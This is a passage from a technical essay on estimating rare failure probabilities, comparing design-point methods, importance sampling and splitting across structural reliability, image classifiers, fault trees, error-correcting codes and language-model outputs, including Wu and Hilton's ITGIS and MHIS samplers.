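with the same curvature κ in every sideways direction. If κ is 0.01, moving one unit sideways shifts the boundary by only 0.005. A typical sample, however, lies about 22.6 units sideways, and there the shift is 2.6.

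| Curvature κ | FORM | SORM | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 (towards the origin) | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.2 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0 (flat) | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| +0.01 (away from the origin) | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

FORM's estimate is about 340,000 times too low in the top row and 70 million times too high in the bottom row. SORM's estimates are much closer, but still more than 20 times too high in both rows.

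FORM is exact for the flat boundary even though the failures are far from the design point. A typical failing sample has a coordinate of about 6.2 in the design point's direction and ordinary values in the other 511 coordinates. It is 23.4 from the origin, more than 22 from the design point, and at an angle of about 75 degrees to the design point's direction. FORM works here because failure depends on a single coordinate, and the design point gives its direction.

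This is compatible with the theory behind the method, which is asymptotic. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) credits Breitung and Hohenbichler with the result that a small neighbourhood of the design point contains most of the failure probability. That result holds as β grows while the number of variables n stays fixed. Failing samples spread sideways by about √n however large β is, so the neighbourhood is small compared with β only when β is much larger than √n. For 512 variables, a neighbourhood a tenth as wide as β would require β = 226, which corresponds to a failure probability below 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰⁰.

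### What engineers concluded

By the early 2000s, reliability researchers were treating dimension as a problem in its own right. *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004) found that procedures that work well with few variables may become impractical with many, although some Monte Carlo methods still work.

In importance sampling, the problem is that the weights can become very uneven in high dimensions. *Importance sampling in high dimensions* (Au and Beck, 2003) gives conditions for avoiding this, one of which is that the proposal's spread should stay close to that of the original variables. If all weights were equal, their average square would be 1. For a proposal centred on the origin but 20% wider in every direction, it is 1.1 in two dimensions and about 80 billion in 512, so a few samples with enormous weights determine the estimate.

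Moving the proposal can do much less harm than widening it. If the proposal is centred on the half-space's design point and keeps its original spread, a sample's weight depends only on its coordinate in the design direction. About 700 draws then estimate the failure probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10%, whether there are 2 variables or 512. For the boundary with κ = −0.01, the same proposal needs about 22,000 draws, compared with 300,000 for plain sampling. The design point still helps guide sampling there, even though FORM's estimate from it is far off.

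Such a regular boundary is a favorable case. In *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008) argued from the geometry of the normal distribution that importance sampling generally does not work in high dimensions. They also questioned the significance of the design point in strongly nonlinear problems. They concluded that choosing a suitable fixed proposal is practically impossible for general high-dimensional nonlinear problems.

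The same geometry affects splitting, which makes small random changes to the samples it keeps. The standard Metropolis–Hastings algorithm changes all coordinates at once and accepts or rejects the changes together. A random step of size 1 in each of 512 coordinates takes a typical sample from distance 22.6 to about 32, where the density is lower by a factor of around e²⁵⁶, so the algorithm almost never accepts it. It would accept much smaller steps, but they would hardly move the samples. Au and Beck introduced a modified version in 2001 that accepts or rejects the change to each coordinate separately, and Katafygiotis and Zuev explain why this avoids the problem.

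Later work is less uniformly negative about FORM. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* describes the same thin shell, and adds that samples concentrate where the shell meets an "equatorial slab". This means that in any fixed direction, a typical sample's coordinate is small compared with its distance from the origin. FORM may still work well in many engineering problems with many variables, but it gives no measure of its own accuracy. The three boundaries in the table above have the same design point and tangent plane, so FORM cannot distinguish them.

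Valdebenito, Pradlwarter and Schuëller (2010) examined dimension and nonlinearity together in *The role of the design point for calculating failure probabilities*. The combination matters because a flat boundary causes no trouble in any dimension, and a curved one may be harmless with two variables. Zhang, Xu and Zio (2025) state more bluntly in *A novel deterministic sampling approach for the reliability analysis of high-dimensional structures* that the design point and its vicinity become less relevant as dimension grows, and that nonlinearity can make the failure region too complex to approximate.

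### Breitung's defence

Karl Breitung, who proved the SORM formula, has spent years defending design points against this trend. His main target is subset simulation, the engineers' form of splitting. Zuev and others recommend it because it needs only a system's inputs and outputs. Breitung's *Is it time to adjust the sails?* replies that the geometry matters whether or not an algorithm uses it. He argues that any method that estimates the probability correctly must somehow find every nearest point of the failure boundary. His *SORM, Design Points, Subset Simulation, and Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2021) calls subset simulation "a disguised importance sampling method" because he sees it as only a numerical way of looking for the neighbourhoods of the design points.

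One of his counterexamples has two variables and two ways to fail. In rotated coordinates s = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and d = (u₁ − u₂)/√2, the two limit-state functions are

g₁ = 0.6 + 0.05d² − 0.1s and g₂ = 5 + s.

The structure fails if either is negative, so the score is the smaller of the two. The nearest failure under g₁ is at s = 6, and the nearest under g₂ is at s = −5, which makes g₂ the main danger. But near the origin g₁ is about 0.6 and g₂ about 5. The score there is g₁, which improves as s increases, so the samples move away from the more likely failures. Only when the threshold falls below 1/9 does the nearest point below it jump to the other side, and by then the samples are too far away to follow. Breitung's runs ended at the wrong design point. A run that finds only those failures should report about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, when the true probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, almost 800 times higher. (Breitung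 prints different coordinates for the two points. The distances here follow from his formulas.)

An earlier example, from the paper on the geometry of limit-state functions, changes the score but not the failure region. The system fails if u₁ > 5 or u₂ < −4, which has probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. With the scores 5 − u₁ and 4 + u₂, subset simulation estimates this probability about correctly. Breitung then replaces 4 + u₂ with an S-shaped curve that crosses zero at the same place, and reports an estimate of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a hundred times too low. The curve as printed should not have this effect. It never exceeds 0.5, so it is the smaller score from the start and leads the samples towards u₂ = −4. Multiplying the curve by 20 leaves the failure region unchanged and produces the behaviour he describes. The curve is then almost flat at 10 near the origin, while 5 − u₁ falls steadily as u₁ increases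 and draws the samples towards u₁ = 5.

Breitung also tried a boundary with four equally distant design points, g = 15 − |u₁u₂|. Of 50 subset simulation runs with 500 samples per stage, nine found all four points, 29 found three, 11 found two and one found only one. He suspects that the estimates are too low as a result, but in this symmetric case they need not be. The four regions are mirror images, so every factor in the product has the same value in each, and a run that loses three regions can still give the right total, even though it misses three of the four ways to fail. When the regions differ, as in the example with g₁ and g₂, losing one can also ruin the estimate.

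Design-point searches can also miss a region. In the example with g₁ and g₂, a search that follows the gradient from the origin goes to the wrong point. Breitung suggests restarting from many places, and also running a fresh global search for the lowest value of g on each of a series of nested spheres. He admits that the spheres take more work than subset simulation. He also admits that FORM and SORM become less efficient as dimension increases, and must then be combined with methods that reduce the number of variables.

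His case also rests on usefulness. He argues that engineers know their failure probabilities are rough, and that learning which combination of conditions causes failure is more useful. A design point identifies that combination, although it describes only the onset of failure. Broccardo and Royset give two load models, one with a heavier tail. Under both, the load exceeds a structure's resistance with probability 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, and the classical reliability index is the same, but the failures differ in severity.

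The dispute is not settled. In a 2021 paper, Breitung thanks Broccardo and a second colleague for confirming an error in Katafygiotis and Zuev's study. But the shell and the half-space calculation above do not depend on that study, and they show that distance alone cannot give a probability.

### Image classifiers

Image classifiers make a good test because they are neural networks with continuous inputs, the pixel values of an image. If we add independent normal noise of standard deviation σ to each value, the failure probability is the chance that the classifier changes its answer. The limit-state function is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label.

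Machine-learning researchers were already using adversarial attacks, which can search for the design point. These attacks look for an *adversarial perturbation*, a small change to an image chosen to make the classifier wrong. If the shortest one has length δ, the nearest failure in standard normal space is at β = δ/σ. The FORM and importance sampling estimators in Thales' *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), a software package for estimating such failure probabilities, both require a most probable failure point. The package offers adversarial attacks as one way to search for it.

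Each handwritten digit in MNIST has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.3, the scale in the package's example, a typical noise vector has length 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. An index of β = 6 corresponds to an adversarial perturbation of length 1.8. If the boundary is flat, random noise more than four times as long as that perturbation causes a misclassification only once in a billion tries. A classifier can be easy to attack and still very reliable under random noise.

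FORM is also sensitive to the quality of the attack. If the shortest perturbation has length 1.8 but the attack finds one of length 2.0, FORM's estimate falls by a factor of 75. Importance sampling can correct much of this if the attack has found the right part of the boundary, but an MNIST image has nine wrong labels, and each may have its own part of the boundary.

Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use attacks to guide sampling towards vulnerable regions. They compared their method with FORM, SORM and an importance sampling method that adjusts its proposal in stages. They report accurate estimates for a variety of models on MNIST and on CIFAR10, whose small colour images have 3,072 values each. They say the method depends on effective attacks and cannot handle very high-dimensional data such as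 ImageNet, whose images have about 150,000 values at the usual resolution. So an approach built on design points can work with thousands of continuous variables, but it fails when there are too many.

In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues handle several failure regions with *dominating points*, which generalise the design point to a set of points. They choose the set so that the half-spaces touching the failure region at these points together cover the whole region. They find the points by mixed integer programming, an optimisation method in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

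Splitting avoids the search for a nearest point. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, object that the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation is a poor measure of how common adversarial examples are, which is the same problem as in the half-space and ball example. They instead estimate the probability of an adversarial example, by splitting on the highest wrong score minus the correct score. Their method needs no gradient and makes no assumption about the network's structure. The algorithm would never finish if the true probability were zero, so they stop it once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, apply splitting to large networks and prove guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples.

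Breitung's objection is still relevant to these methods. The classifier's score is the smallest of its margins against the wrong labels, just as the function in his example is the smaller of g₁ and g₂. If one label has the smallest margin near the clean image but another causes most failures under noise, splitting may steer samples toward the wrong one. How often this happens in real classifiers is an empirical question.

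### What only discrete inputs take away

The half-space and the ball are continuous counterparts of the strings of a's and b's, where failure sets had very different total probabilities even though their most likely members were equally likely. So even in continuous space, a distance gives a probability only with an assumption about the shape of the failure region. Design-point methods can miss a whole failure region in continuous space as well as in text.

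Continuous problems can also lack a usable gradient. A random forest averages the answers of many decision trees, so its output is constant inside box-shaped regions and jumps at their boundaries. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* deals with structural models whose output is only one of several states. But because the inputs are continuous in both cases, an engineer who has one safe point and one failing point can test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the change, and repeat. Twenty halvings locate a boundary to within a millionth of the original gap, and repeating the search from several nearby places reveals the boundary's slope and curvature. This search cannot continue between two strings that differ in one token, because they have no midpoint to test.

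Continuity also lets an engineer check FORM's assumption that the boundary is flat. On the boundary with κ = −0.01, an engineer who moves 20 units sideways from the design point finds the boundary 2 units closer than the tangent plane. With hundreds of variables there are many directions to check, but each check is well defined, whereas strings have no tangent plane to check against.

The proposal that needed only 700 draws also depends on continuous coordinates. It adds the same vector to every sample, which moves each one closer to failure whatever its other 511 coordinates are. Strings have no equivalent operation, because the effect of a token depends on its context. Engineers' variables also tend to have a physically meaningful order, which the tokens in a vocabulary lack. For example, a heavier load generally brings a structure closer to collapse, and it stays further along its axis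 after the transformation to normal variables.

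## Discrete systems in which a few failures dominate

Engineers and coding theorists have estimated rare failures in discrete systems for decades. A pump either works or fails, and a noisy channel either flips a bit or transmits it correctly. Neither system has a tangent plane, but both fields use a counterpart of the design point, which is the most probable combination of faults that causes a failure. So discreteness alone does not rule out the method for text. If the method fails for text, it must be because prompts and responses lack some other property that these systems have.

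### Minimal cut sets

A *fault tree* is a diagram of how component failures combine to bring down a system. *Fault Tree Analysis*, by Ruijters and Stoelinga, gives the example of a small computer with one bus (the connection that its parts share), one power supply, two processors, and three memory units. The computer needs only one of the processors and two of the memory units. A *cut set* is a group of components whose joint failure brings the system down, and it is *minimal* if it contains no smaller cut set. While the computer is in use, it has six minimal cut sets: the bus alone, the power supply alone, the two processors together, and each of the three pairs of memory units.

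The state of this computer is a string of seven symbols, each "works" or "failed". The states in which a given cut set has failed form a subcube, and the failure set is a union of six of these. If components fail independently, with probabilities qᵢ, the probability of a cut set is the product of its members' probabilities. Adding these products gives the *rare-event approximation*:

p ≈ Σ ∏ qᵢ, with one product for each minimal cut set.

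If every component fails with probability 0.01, the bus and the power supply contribute 0.01 each and the four pairs contribute 0.0001 each, for a total of 0.0204. The exact probability of system failure is 0.0203. The bus and the power supply are only two of the six cut sets, but they account for 98% of the total.

The bounds on p also become much tighter than they were for strings. The failure probability is at least that of the most probable cut set, and at most K times that, where K is the number of minimal cut sets. Here K is 6, although 116 of the computer's 128 states are failures.

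The sum is never too low if the list of cut sets is complete, but it counts a state twice if two cut sets fail together. Ruijters and Stoelinga give an example with ten independent cut sets of probability 0.1 each, where the sum is 1 and the true probability is 0.65. Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2017), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, study a sampler that removes this error. It picks one cut set at random, in proportion to its probability, makes its members fail, and draws the other components as usual. It then counts how many cut sets have failed, and multiplies the sum by the average reciprocal of that count across samples.

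For example, if three memory units fail independently with probability 0.1 each, the failure probabilities of the three pairs sum to 0.03. After the sampler makes one pair fail, the third unit still works 90% of the time, and the count of failed pairs is 1. Otherwise all three pairs have failed and the count is 3. The average of one over the count is 0.9 + 0.1/3 = 0.933, and 0.03 × 0.933 is 0.028, the exact probability that at least one pair fails. Owen and colleagues prove a variance bound which implies that the relative error after n samples is at most √((s/p − 1)/n), where s is the sum and p is the exact probability. The bound therefore depends on the ratio of s to p, and not on how small p is. In a power-grid problem, they estimated some probabilities below 10⁻²² to within about 0.24% from 10,000 samples.

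In practice, a few causes often seem to dominate. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), in many past analyses fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the failure probability. The handbook also calls results of 10⁻⁹ or lower "fictitious", because they generally mean that the analyst has overlooked a more likely way to fail. A typical omission is a cause that several components share. For example, two redundant pumps that each fail with probability 0.001 both fail with probability 10⁻⁶ if they are independent. If a manufacturing defect with probability 10⁻⁵ disables both, the true probability is about eleven times as high.

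### Sampling guided by the most probable cut

A large network can have too many cut sets to list, but the most probable one can still guide importance sampling. Pierre L'Ecuyer and three colleagues developed such a method in 2011 for networks whose links fail. *Approximate Zero-Variance Importance Sampling for Static Network Reliability Estimation with Node Failures* (Rai, Valenzuela and colleagues, 2016) adapts it to networks whose nodes fail. In that paper's problem, the network fails when no working path connects a source to a terminal.

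The sampler decides the fate of the nodes one at a time. Suppose it knew u₀, the probability that the network fails if the current node fails, and u₁, the same probability if the node works, both given the nodes already decided. It could then make the node fail with probability

q·u₀ / (q·u₀ + (1 − q)·u₁),

where q is the node's real failure probability. That would be the ideal proposal for importance sampling. Since u₀ and u₁ are unknown, the sampler replaces each with the probability of the most probable cut in what remains of the network.

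The most probable cut is easy to find, unlike the most likely failing string of a general language model. If each node has a capacity proportional to log(1/q), the most probable cut is the one with the smallest total capacity, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities. A standard maximum-flow algorithm finds this cut efficiently.

One of the test networks is a dodecahedron with 20 nodes, each linked to three others. It is most likely to be disconnected by the loss of all three neighbours of the source or all three neighbours of the terminal. If each node fails with probability 0.001, these two cuts contribute 2 × 10⁻⁹ to the probability of disconnection. Rai and colleagues estimated the full probability at 2.006 × 10⁻⁹ from a million samples, with a 95% confidence interval narrower than 0.1%. Plain sampling would need about 50 billion samples to get within 10%.

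They also studied a train-control network with 164 nodes. Its estimated failure probability is about 16 times the square of the node failure probability, which is what sixteen two-node cuts would give. One cut accounts for only a sixteenth of that total, but guiding the sampling by one cut at a time was enough to keep the standard deviation of a single weighted sample at about 2.1 times the mean as node failure probabilities fell from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹.

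### A five-bit code

Error-correcting codes add redundant bits to a message so that a receiver can correct errors. In the simplest example, the sender transmits the same bit five times and the receiver takes a majority vote. The channel flips each copy independently with probability ε = 0.01, and the vote is wrong if at least three of the five copies flip.

| Flips | Failing patterns | Probability of each | Total | Share of failures |
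|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 9.80 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.80 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.5% |
| 4 | 5 | 9.90 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.95 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.00 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001% |

The failure probability is 9.85 × 10⁻⁶, and the ten three-flip patterns account for over 99% of it. Each extra flip multiplies a pattern's probability by about 1/99, and the number of patterns does not grow to compensate. A search that finds only one of the three-flip patterns captures just a tenth of the failure probability. In the earlier example of at least eight b's, the strings with exactly eight also account for most of the probability (86%), but there are 125,970 of them.

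The sampler for networks also works here. Before sampling the first bit, it compares the most probable way to fail if that bit flips with the most probable way to fail if it doesn't. Both involve three flips in total, so it flips the first bit with probability 0.50. The ideal probability is 0.60, because six of the ten three-flip patterns include the first bit, and the sampler doesn't account for the number of patterns. The weights correct for this difference, and about 24 samples still give the failure probability to within 10%, compared with ten million for plain sampling.

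### Error floors

Modern communication systems often use *low-density parity-check codes*, or LDPC codes, in which the bits have to satisfy many small parity checks. An ideal decoder would be too slow, so receivers use an approximate, iterative one. As the channel becomes less noisy, the error rate falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Engineers call the slower part the *error floor*. It comes from a small number of noise patterns that the approximate decoder fails to correct. These patterns cause most of the errors that remain when the channel is quiet, although they account for only a small share when it is noisy.

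Suppose 100 patterns of five bit flips defeat a decoder, and still defeat it when other bits flip too. If each bit flips with probability ε, these patterns contribute about 100ε⁵ to the probability of failure, which is 10⁻⁸ at ε = 0.01 and 10⁻¹³ at ε = 0.001. Stepanov's *The error-floor of LDPC codes in the Laplacian channel* says that simulation cannot measure bit error rates below about 10⁻⁹. Engineers therefore look for the damaging patterns directly.

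They call these patterns *instantons*, a term from physics. *Instantons causing iterative decoding to cycle* (2011) defines an instanton as a local maximum of the noise density among the noise patterns that make the decoder fail. When the noise is normally distributed, the most probable instanton is a design point. *Provably efficient instanton search algorithm for LP decoding of LDPC codes* (2008) extends the search to a channel that only flips bits, where an instanton is a set of flipped positions. Each search returns one instanton, so engineers repeat it many times. *Instanton-based Techniques for Analysis and Reduction of Error Floors of LDPC Codes* (2009) uses the instantons collected this way to estimate the error rate.

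The most probable pattern does not always account for most of the errors. For one code, Stepanov writes the bit error rate as a sum of terms of roughly exp(−ls), where s is the signal-to-noise ratio and l measures how much noise a pattern requires. For the three leading patterns, l is 7.6, 8.0 and 8.0. If their prefactors are equal, the second and third together contribute 27% as much as the first at s = 5, but 90% as much at s = 2. *Instanton analysis of Low-Density-Parity-Check codes in the error-floor regime* describes the same competition at intermediate noise levels between the nearest instanton and more distant ones that occupy a larger volume of the noise space.

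Counting the failing patterns can be as hard as finding one. *Fail fast* (2025), a study of error correction for quantum computers, uses a *failure spectrum* f(w), the fraction of patterns with w faults that cause failure. For some codes, an exact formula gives the first nonzero value. The toric code of distance 10 stores information in 200 quantum bits, and its smallest failing patterns have five flips. The formula gives 10 × 252 = 2,520 of these among 2.5 billion five-flip patterns, or about one in a million, so a random search through five-flip patterns would rarely find one.

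*Rare Event Simulation of Quantum Error-Correcting Circuits* (2025) reports the same difficulty for complete circuits and uses splitting instead. *Fail fast* also uses a form of splitting, one that needs no score for nearness to failure. This method estimates the ratios between failure rates at successive noise levels, so it can start at noise levels where failures are common and work down to those where they are rare.

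### The conditions behind the domination

Suppose every component fails with probability ε, and Aₖ is the number of minimal cut sets with k members. The rare-event sum is then a series with terms Aₖεᵏ, and the smallest cut sets dominate if εᵏ shrinks faster than Aₖ grows as k increases. For a fixed system, this always happens once ε is small enough. The argument for FORM uses a similar limit, in which β grows while the number of variables stays fixed.

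If the system grows instead, the number of cut sets can rise faster than the probability of each one falls. Botev, L'Ecuyer and colleagues (2015) note in *Static network reliability estimation under the Marshall-Olkin copula* that the sampler based on the most probable cut keeps its relative error bounded as links in a fixed network become more reliable, but eventually becomes inefficient as networks grow. Splitting is the best method they know for very large networks whose many alternative paths make them reliable.

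Other studies make the same distinction between reliable components and redundancy. Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2018), in *Path-ZVA*, use the shortest paths to failure to guide sampling in systems that change over time. They report that the method works well when a system is dependable because of reliable components, and less well when it is dependable because of high redundancy. *An Adaptive Zero-Variance Importance Sampling Approximation for Static Network Dependability Evaluation* blends an estimate from cuts, which is too low, with one from working paths, which is too high. The blend is often more efficient when safety comes from many paths.

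The product formula relies on independence, as the two pumps showed. Botev and colleagues handle shared causes by modelling *shocks*, independent events that each disable a whole group of components. They treat each shock as a single component, so the method needs a manageable list of independent causes.

The last condition is monotonicity, meaning that another fault never repairs the system. Under this condition, a cut set needs to include only the components that must fail. Without monotonicity, the description of a failure must also include the components that have to keep working, and there may be many more such descriptions to find.

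### Prompts and responses under the same conditions

In a typical prompt, several tokens are plausible at most positions, so there is no default state with a few rare departures from it. Choosing a distribution D in which tokens are independent satisfies one of the argument's conditions, but the number of alternative tokens can still make the argument fail.

If all 50,000 tokens are equally likely, a failure that needs three particular tokens in particular places has probability 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A failure that needs four is 50,000 times less likely. But if each of the four places accepts any of 20 near-synonyms, the failure has 160,000 versions, which together are about three times as likely as the three-token failure. The failure that needs the fewest tokens therefore dominates only if longer ones don't have many more versions.

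In real messages the tokens are also far from independent. A change of topic or language, or a pasted document, changes hundreds of tokens at once. These changes resemble the shocks of Botev and colleagues, but there is no complete list of such causes with their probabilities. Stepanov's results suggest that a code's error floor under one kind of noise does not determine its error floor under another. Likewise, the prompts that dominate under a researcher's D may differ from those that dominate among real users.

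Monotonicity is the hardest condition to meet. It has meaning only if tokens can be divided into "working" and "failed", and a vocabulary doesn't divide that way. One word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, and another, such as "not", can turn it back. In Wu and Hilton's problem, a token that raises the target's logit may raise a competitor's logit even more.

Responses can come closer to having a few dominant failures. Software that samples a response divides every logit by a *temperature* T before converting the logits to probabilities. If the highest-logit token at each step is the default and any other choice is a fault, then a fault whose logit is lower by Δ is exp(−Δ/T) times as likely as the default. As T approaches zero, the probability of a whole response approaches exp(−S/T), where S is the sum of Δ over its faults, and the failing responses with the smallest S dominate.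 Temperature plays the same role here as noise in a channel.

At an ordinary temperature of 1, a few failures may not dominate. Suppose one harmful response has a total gap of 10 and a thousand others each have a total gap of 15. Ignoring normalising factors, the thousand together are about seven times as likely as the single response at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the single response is about 22 times as likely as the thousand together. The faults are also not independent, since each choice changes the logits at every later step. Whether a few responses dominate therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature, and has to be checked in each case.

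### Discrete outputs with continuous inputs

Discrete outputs are a much smaller obstacle if the inputs are continuous. For example, each box-shaped region of failures in a random forest still has a point nearest the origin.

Bai and colleagues find these points by solving a series of integer programs. For a forest, they introduce a 0-or-1 variable for each comparison that a tree can make, such as whether the third input is below 2.5, and further variables for the branch where each tree ends up. Linear constraints tie the variables together and require the forest's output to reach the failure threshold. For a neural network, the 0-or-1 variables record which neurons are active. The solver minimises the distance to the centre of the input distribution, which gives the first dominating point. They then take the plane through that point perpendicular to the line from the centre, exclude everything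 beyond it, and search for the nearest failure in what remains, repeating until no failures are left. Importance sampling uses an equally weighted mixture of normal distributions centred on the points.

They tested the method on two classifiers of telescope images, with each image described by ten numbers. Starting from an image that both classifiers got right, they added Gaussian noise and estimated the probability that the classification would change. They found 53 dominating points for a forest of ten trees and 217 for a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, so even a very small network can have hundreds of dominating failures. With 50,000 samples, both confidence intervals were tight.

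The efficiency theorem does not cover forests, although the experiments include them. It assumes that failure stays possible as the failure threshold rises without limit, but a forest's output has a maximum. The evidence that the method works on forests therefore comes from experiments at ordinary thresholds.

Integer programming could in principle search for x* too, with a 0-or-1 variable for each possible token at each position. But the rest of the procedure relies on geometry: after finding one point, Bai and colleagues can remove a whole half-space because every point in it is at least as far from the centre. A failing string has no comparable region to remove, and removing strings one at a time would take far too long.

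*Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* presents a method that uses only the state a structural model outputs, and allows for runs that crash without producing one. The method first searches for failures on nested spheres in standard normal space, chosen so that the probability outside each sphere is a tenth of that outside the previous one (0.1, 0.01 and so on). With ten variables, its rule for spacing the test points requires 1,242 model runs to cover the spheres down to a probability of 10⁻⁹. The search can still miss a narrow failure region that lies between the points.

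Once a run fails, the method adds candidate points around the failure and keeps those whose two nearest tested neighbours are in different states, since the failure surface probably passes close to them. At each step it compares these candidates with the untested points on the spheres and runs the model at the point expected to classify the most probability mass. The tested points then serve as a fast substitute for the model, and importance sampling with this substitute estimates the failure probability.

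The method assumes that failures are not scattered over too many tiny, separate regions. Eshra and colleagues' rule for turning normal variables into prompts makes the inputs formally continuous, so one could run the method on a language model. But prompts in neighbouring cells may have unrelated meanings. A safe result at one point would then be little evidence about the cells around it, and failures could be scattered widely enough to violate the method's assumption.

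## Token replacement and embedding neighbourhoods as substitutes for distance

An engineer can move towards an unknown design point in small steps, because each step in the right direction brings the structure slightly closer to failure. Local search in token space uses the same idea without a tangent plane. It starts from a string, changes a token, checks whether the new string scores closer to failure, and repeats. This works only if strings treated as neighbours get similar scores. Estimating the probability of failure from the search also requires knowing how likely each string is.

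### Why local search might work

Theory offers some reason to expect gradual behaviour from transformers. The *sensitivity* of a yes-or-no function at a string is the number of positions where changing one symbol changes the answer. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes sensitivity as an analogue of the smoothness of continuous functions. According to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), a transformer can fit a sensitive function on long inputs only at a sharp minimum of the training loss, where small parameter changes would ruin the fit. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related bias for randomly initialised transformers. On long enough inputs, almost all of them have strings where changing any one symbol leaves the answer the same.

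The bias has exceptions at practical input lengths. The function FIRST returns the first symbol of its input, so changing that symbol always changes the answer. The 2026 theory predicts that transformers cannot learn FIRST, but they learn it in the same paper's experiments.

Low average sensitivity is also nearly uninformative when failures are rare. Suppose all strings are equally likely and one in a billion fails. If we pick a string at random and change one token at random, the chance that exactly one of the two strings fails is at most two in a billion, whatever the failure set. Average sensitivity is therefore tiny even if the failing strings are isolated from one another, and by the edge-isoperimetric argument those strings still have many safe neighbours.

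A better reason to use local search is that a score is available. In Wu and Hilton's problem, every token can affect the target's logit, so changes in that logit can show whether a replacement helped, long before the target has the highest logit. They built two importance samplers that use this score.

### Reweighting each position separately

*Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling*, or ITGIS, changes how often each token appears at each position, but keeps the positions independent. If pᵢ(x) is the probability of token x at position i under D, the proposal is

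qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) · exp(sᵢ(x)/T),

where sᵢ(x) is a score for how much the token helps the target. The temperature T controls how strongly the scores count. A token that scores 2.3T more than another becomes ten times as frequent relative to it. A high T leaves the proposal close to D, and a low T concentrates it on the tokens with the highest scores.

The score is an average gradient. A model represents each token by a vector, its *embedding*, and one backward pass through the network gives the rate at which the target logit changes as that vector moves. This yields a linear estimate of the effect of putting any token in the vocabulary at that position. ITGIS averages these estimates over strings drawn from the proposal. But the proposal itself depends on the scores, so the method refines the two together:

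1. Set every score to zero, so that the first proposal is D itself.
2. Draw 256 strings from the current proposal and compute the gradient of the target logit on each.
3. Average the gradients, and blend the result with those of earlier batches, giving each batch 0.9 times the weight of the one after it.
4. Use the same 256 strings for an importance sampling estimate, in which each failing string counts with weight D(x)/q(x).
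5. Compute a new proposal from the new scores and go back to step 2.

After 256 batches, the method reports the average of the 256 estimates.

ITGIS has trouble when failure depends on a combination of tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens match. Suppose that 50,000 tokens are equally likely at both positions and that the target wins exactly when they match, which has probability 2 × 10⁻⁵. No token at either position raises the average target logit, because the other position matches it in only one of 50,000 strings. All the scores at a position are then equal and the proposal stays at D. No proposal with independent positions can beat plain sampling here. The ideal proposal would spread all its probability evenly over the 50,000 matching pairs, which is impossible when each position is sampled independently.

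Random variation between batches could make this worse by favouring one token at both positions. If the proposal concentrated on a single matching pair, the estimate would consistently be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, the probability of that pair alone. An engineer makes the same error by centring a proposal on one of two design points.

### Walking through strings one token at a time

Wu and Hilton's other sampler, *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* or MHIS, scores the whole string. Its proposal is

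q(x) ∝ D(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T),

where Mₜ(x) is the target's logit on input x. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, because its normalising constant is a sum over all strings. MHIS instead takes a random walk that visits strings with the right frequencies in the long run.

At each step, the algorithm picks a position at random and computes the gradient there. It draws a replacement token with probability proportional to pᵢ(x′)·exp(gradient/T), and then runs the model on the new string x′. It accepts the change with probability min(1, r), where

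r = [q(x′) · φ(x | x′)] / [q(x) · φ(x′ | x)]

and φ(x′ | x) is the chance of suggesting x′ from x. The unknown constant cancels in this ratio. If the algorithm rejects the change, it counts the old string again. The walk tends towards higher target logits but also accepts some steps down, which it must do to explore.

Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks at once, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and kept the next 2,048. They estimated the normalising constant from the same samples, so the final estimate reduces to

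p ≈ Σ exp(−Mₜ(x)/T) over the failing samples ÷ Σ exp(−Mₜ(x)/T) over all samples.

The pseudocode in Wu and Hilton's paper inverts the weight, but the formulas in the text are correct. The samples with the lowest target logits carry the most weight in the denominator, and the walk visits these strings least. Wu and Hilton report that the method of estimating the constant made little difference in practice, and that most of the error came from other steps.

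MHIS can handle the matching example because it computes the gradient at an actual string. If the second-to-last token is "cat", the gradient at the last position can favour "cat". Suppose a match raises the logit by L and the gradient captures this exactly. The walk changes one token at a time, so it has to break one match before it can form another. With T chosen so that exp(L/T) = 50,000, about half of the samples match and the walk often moves between matches in this way. If T were half as large, it would break a match only about once in 50,000 attempts. If none of the walks ever left their matches, every sample would be a failure and the estimated probability would be 1.

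The choice of T therefore matters. Wu and Hilton tried nine values between 0.2 and 5 and kept the one that worked best on target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³.

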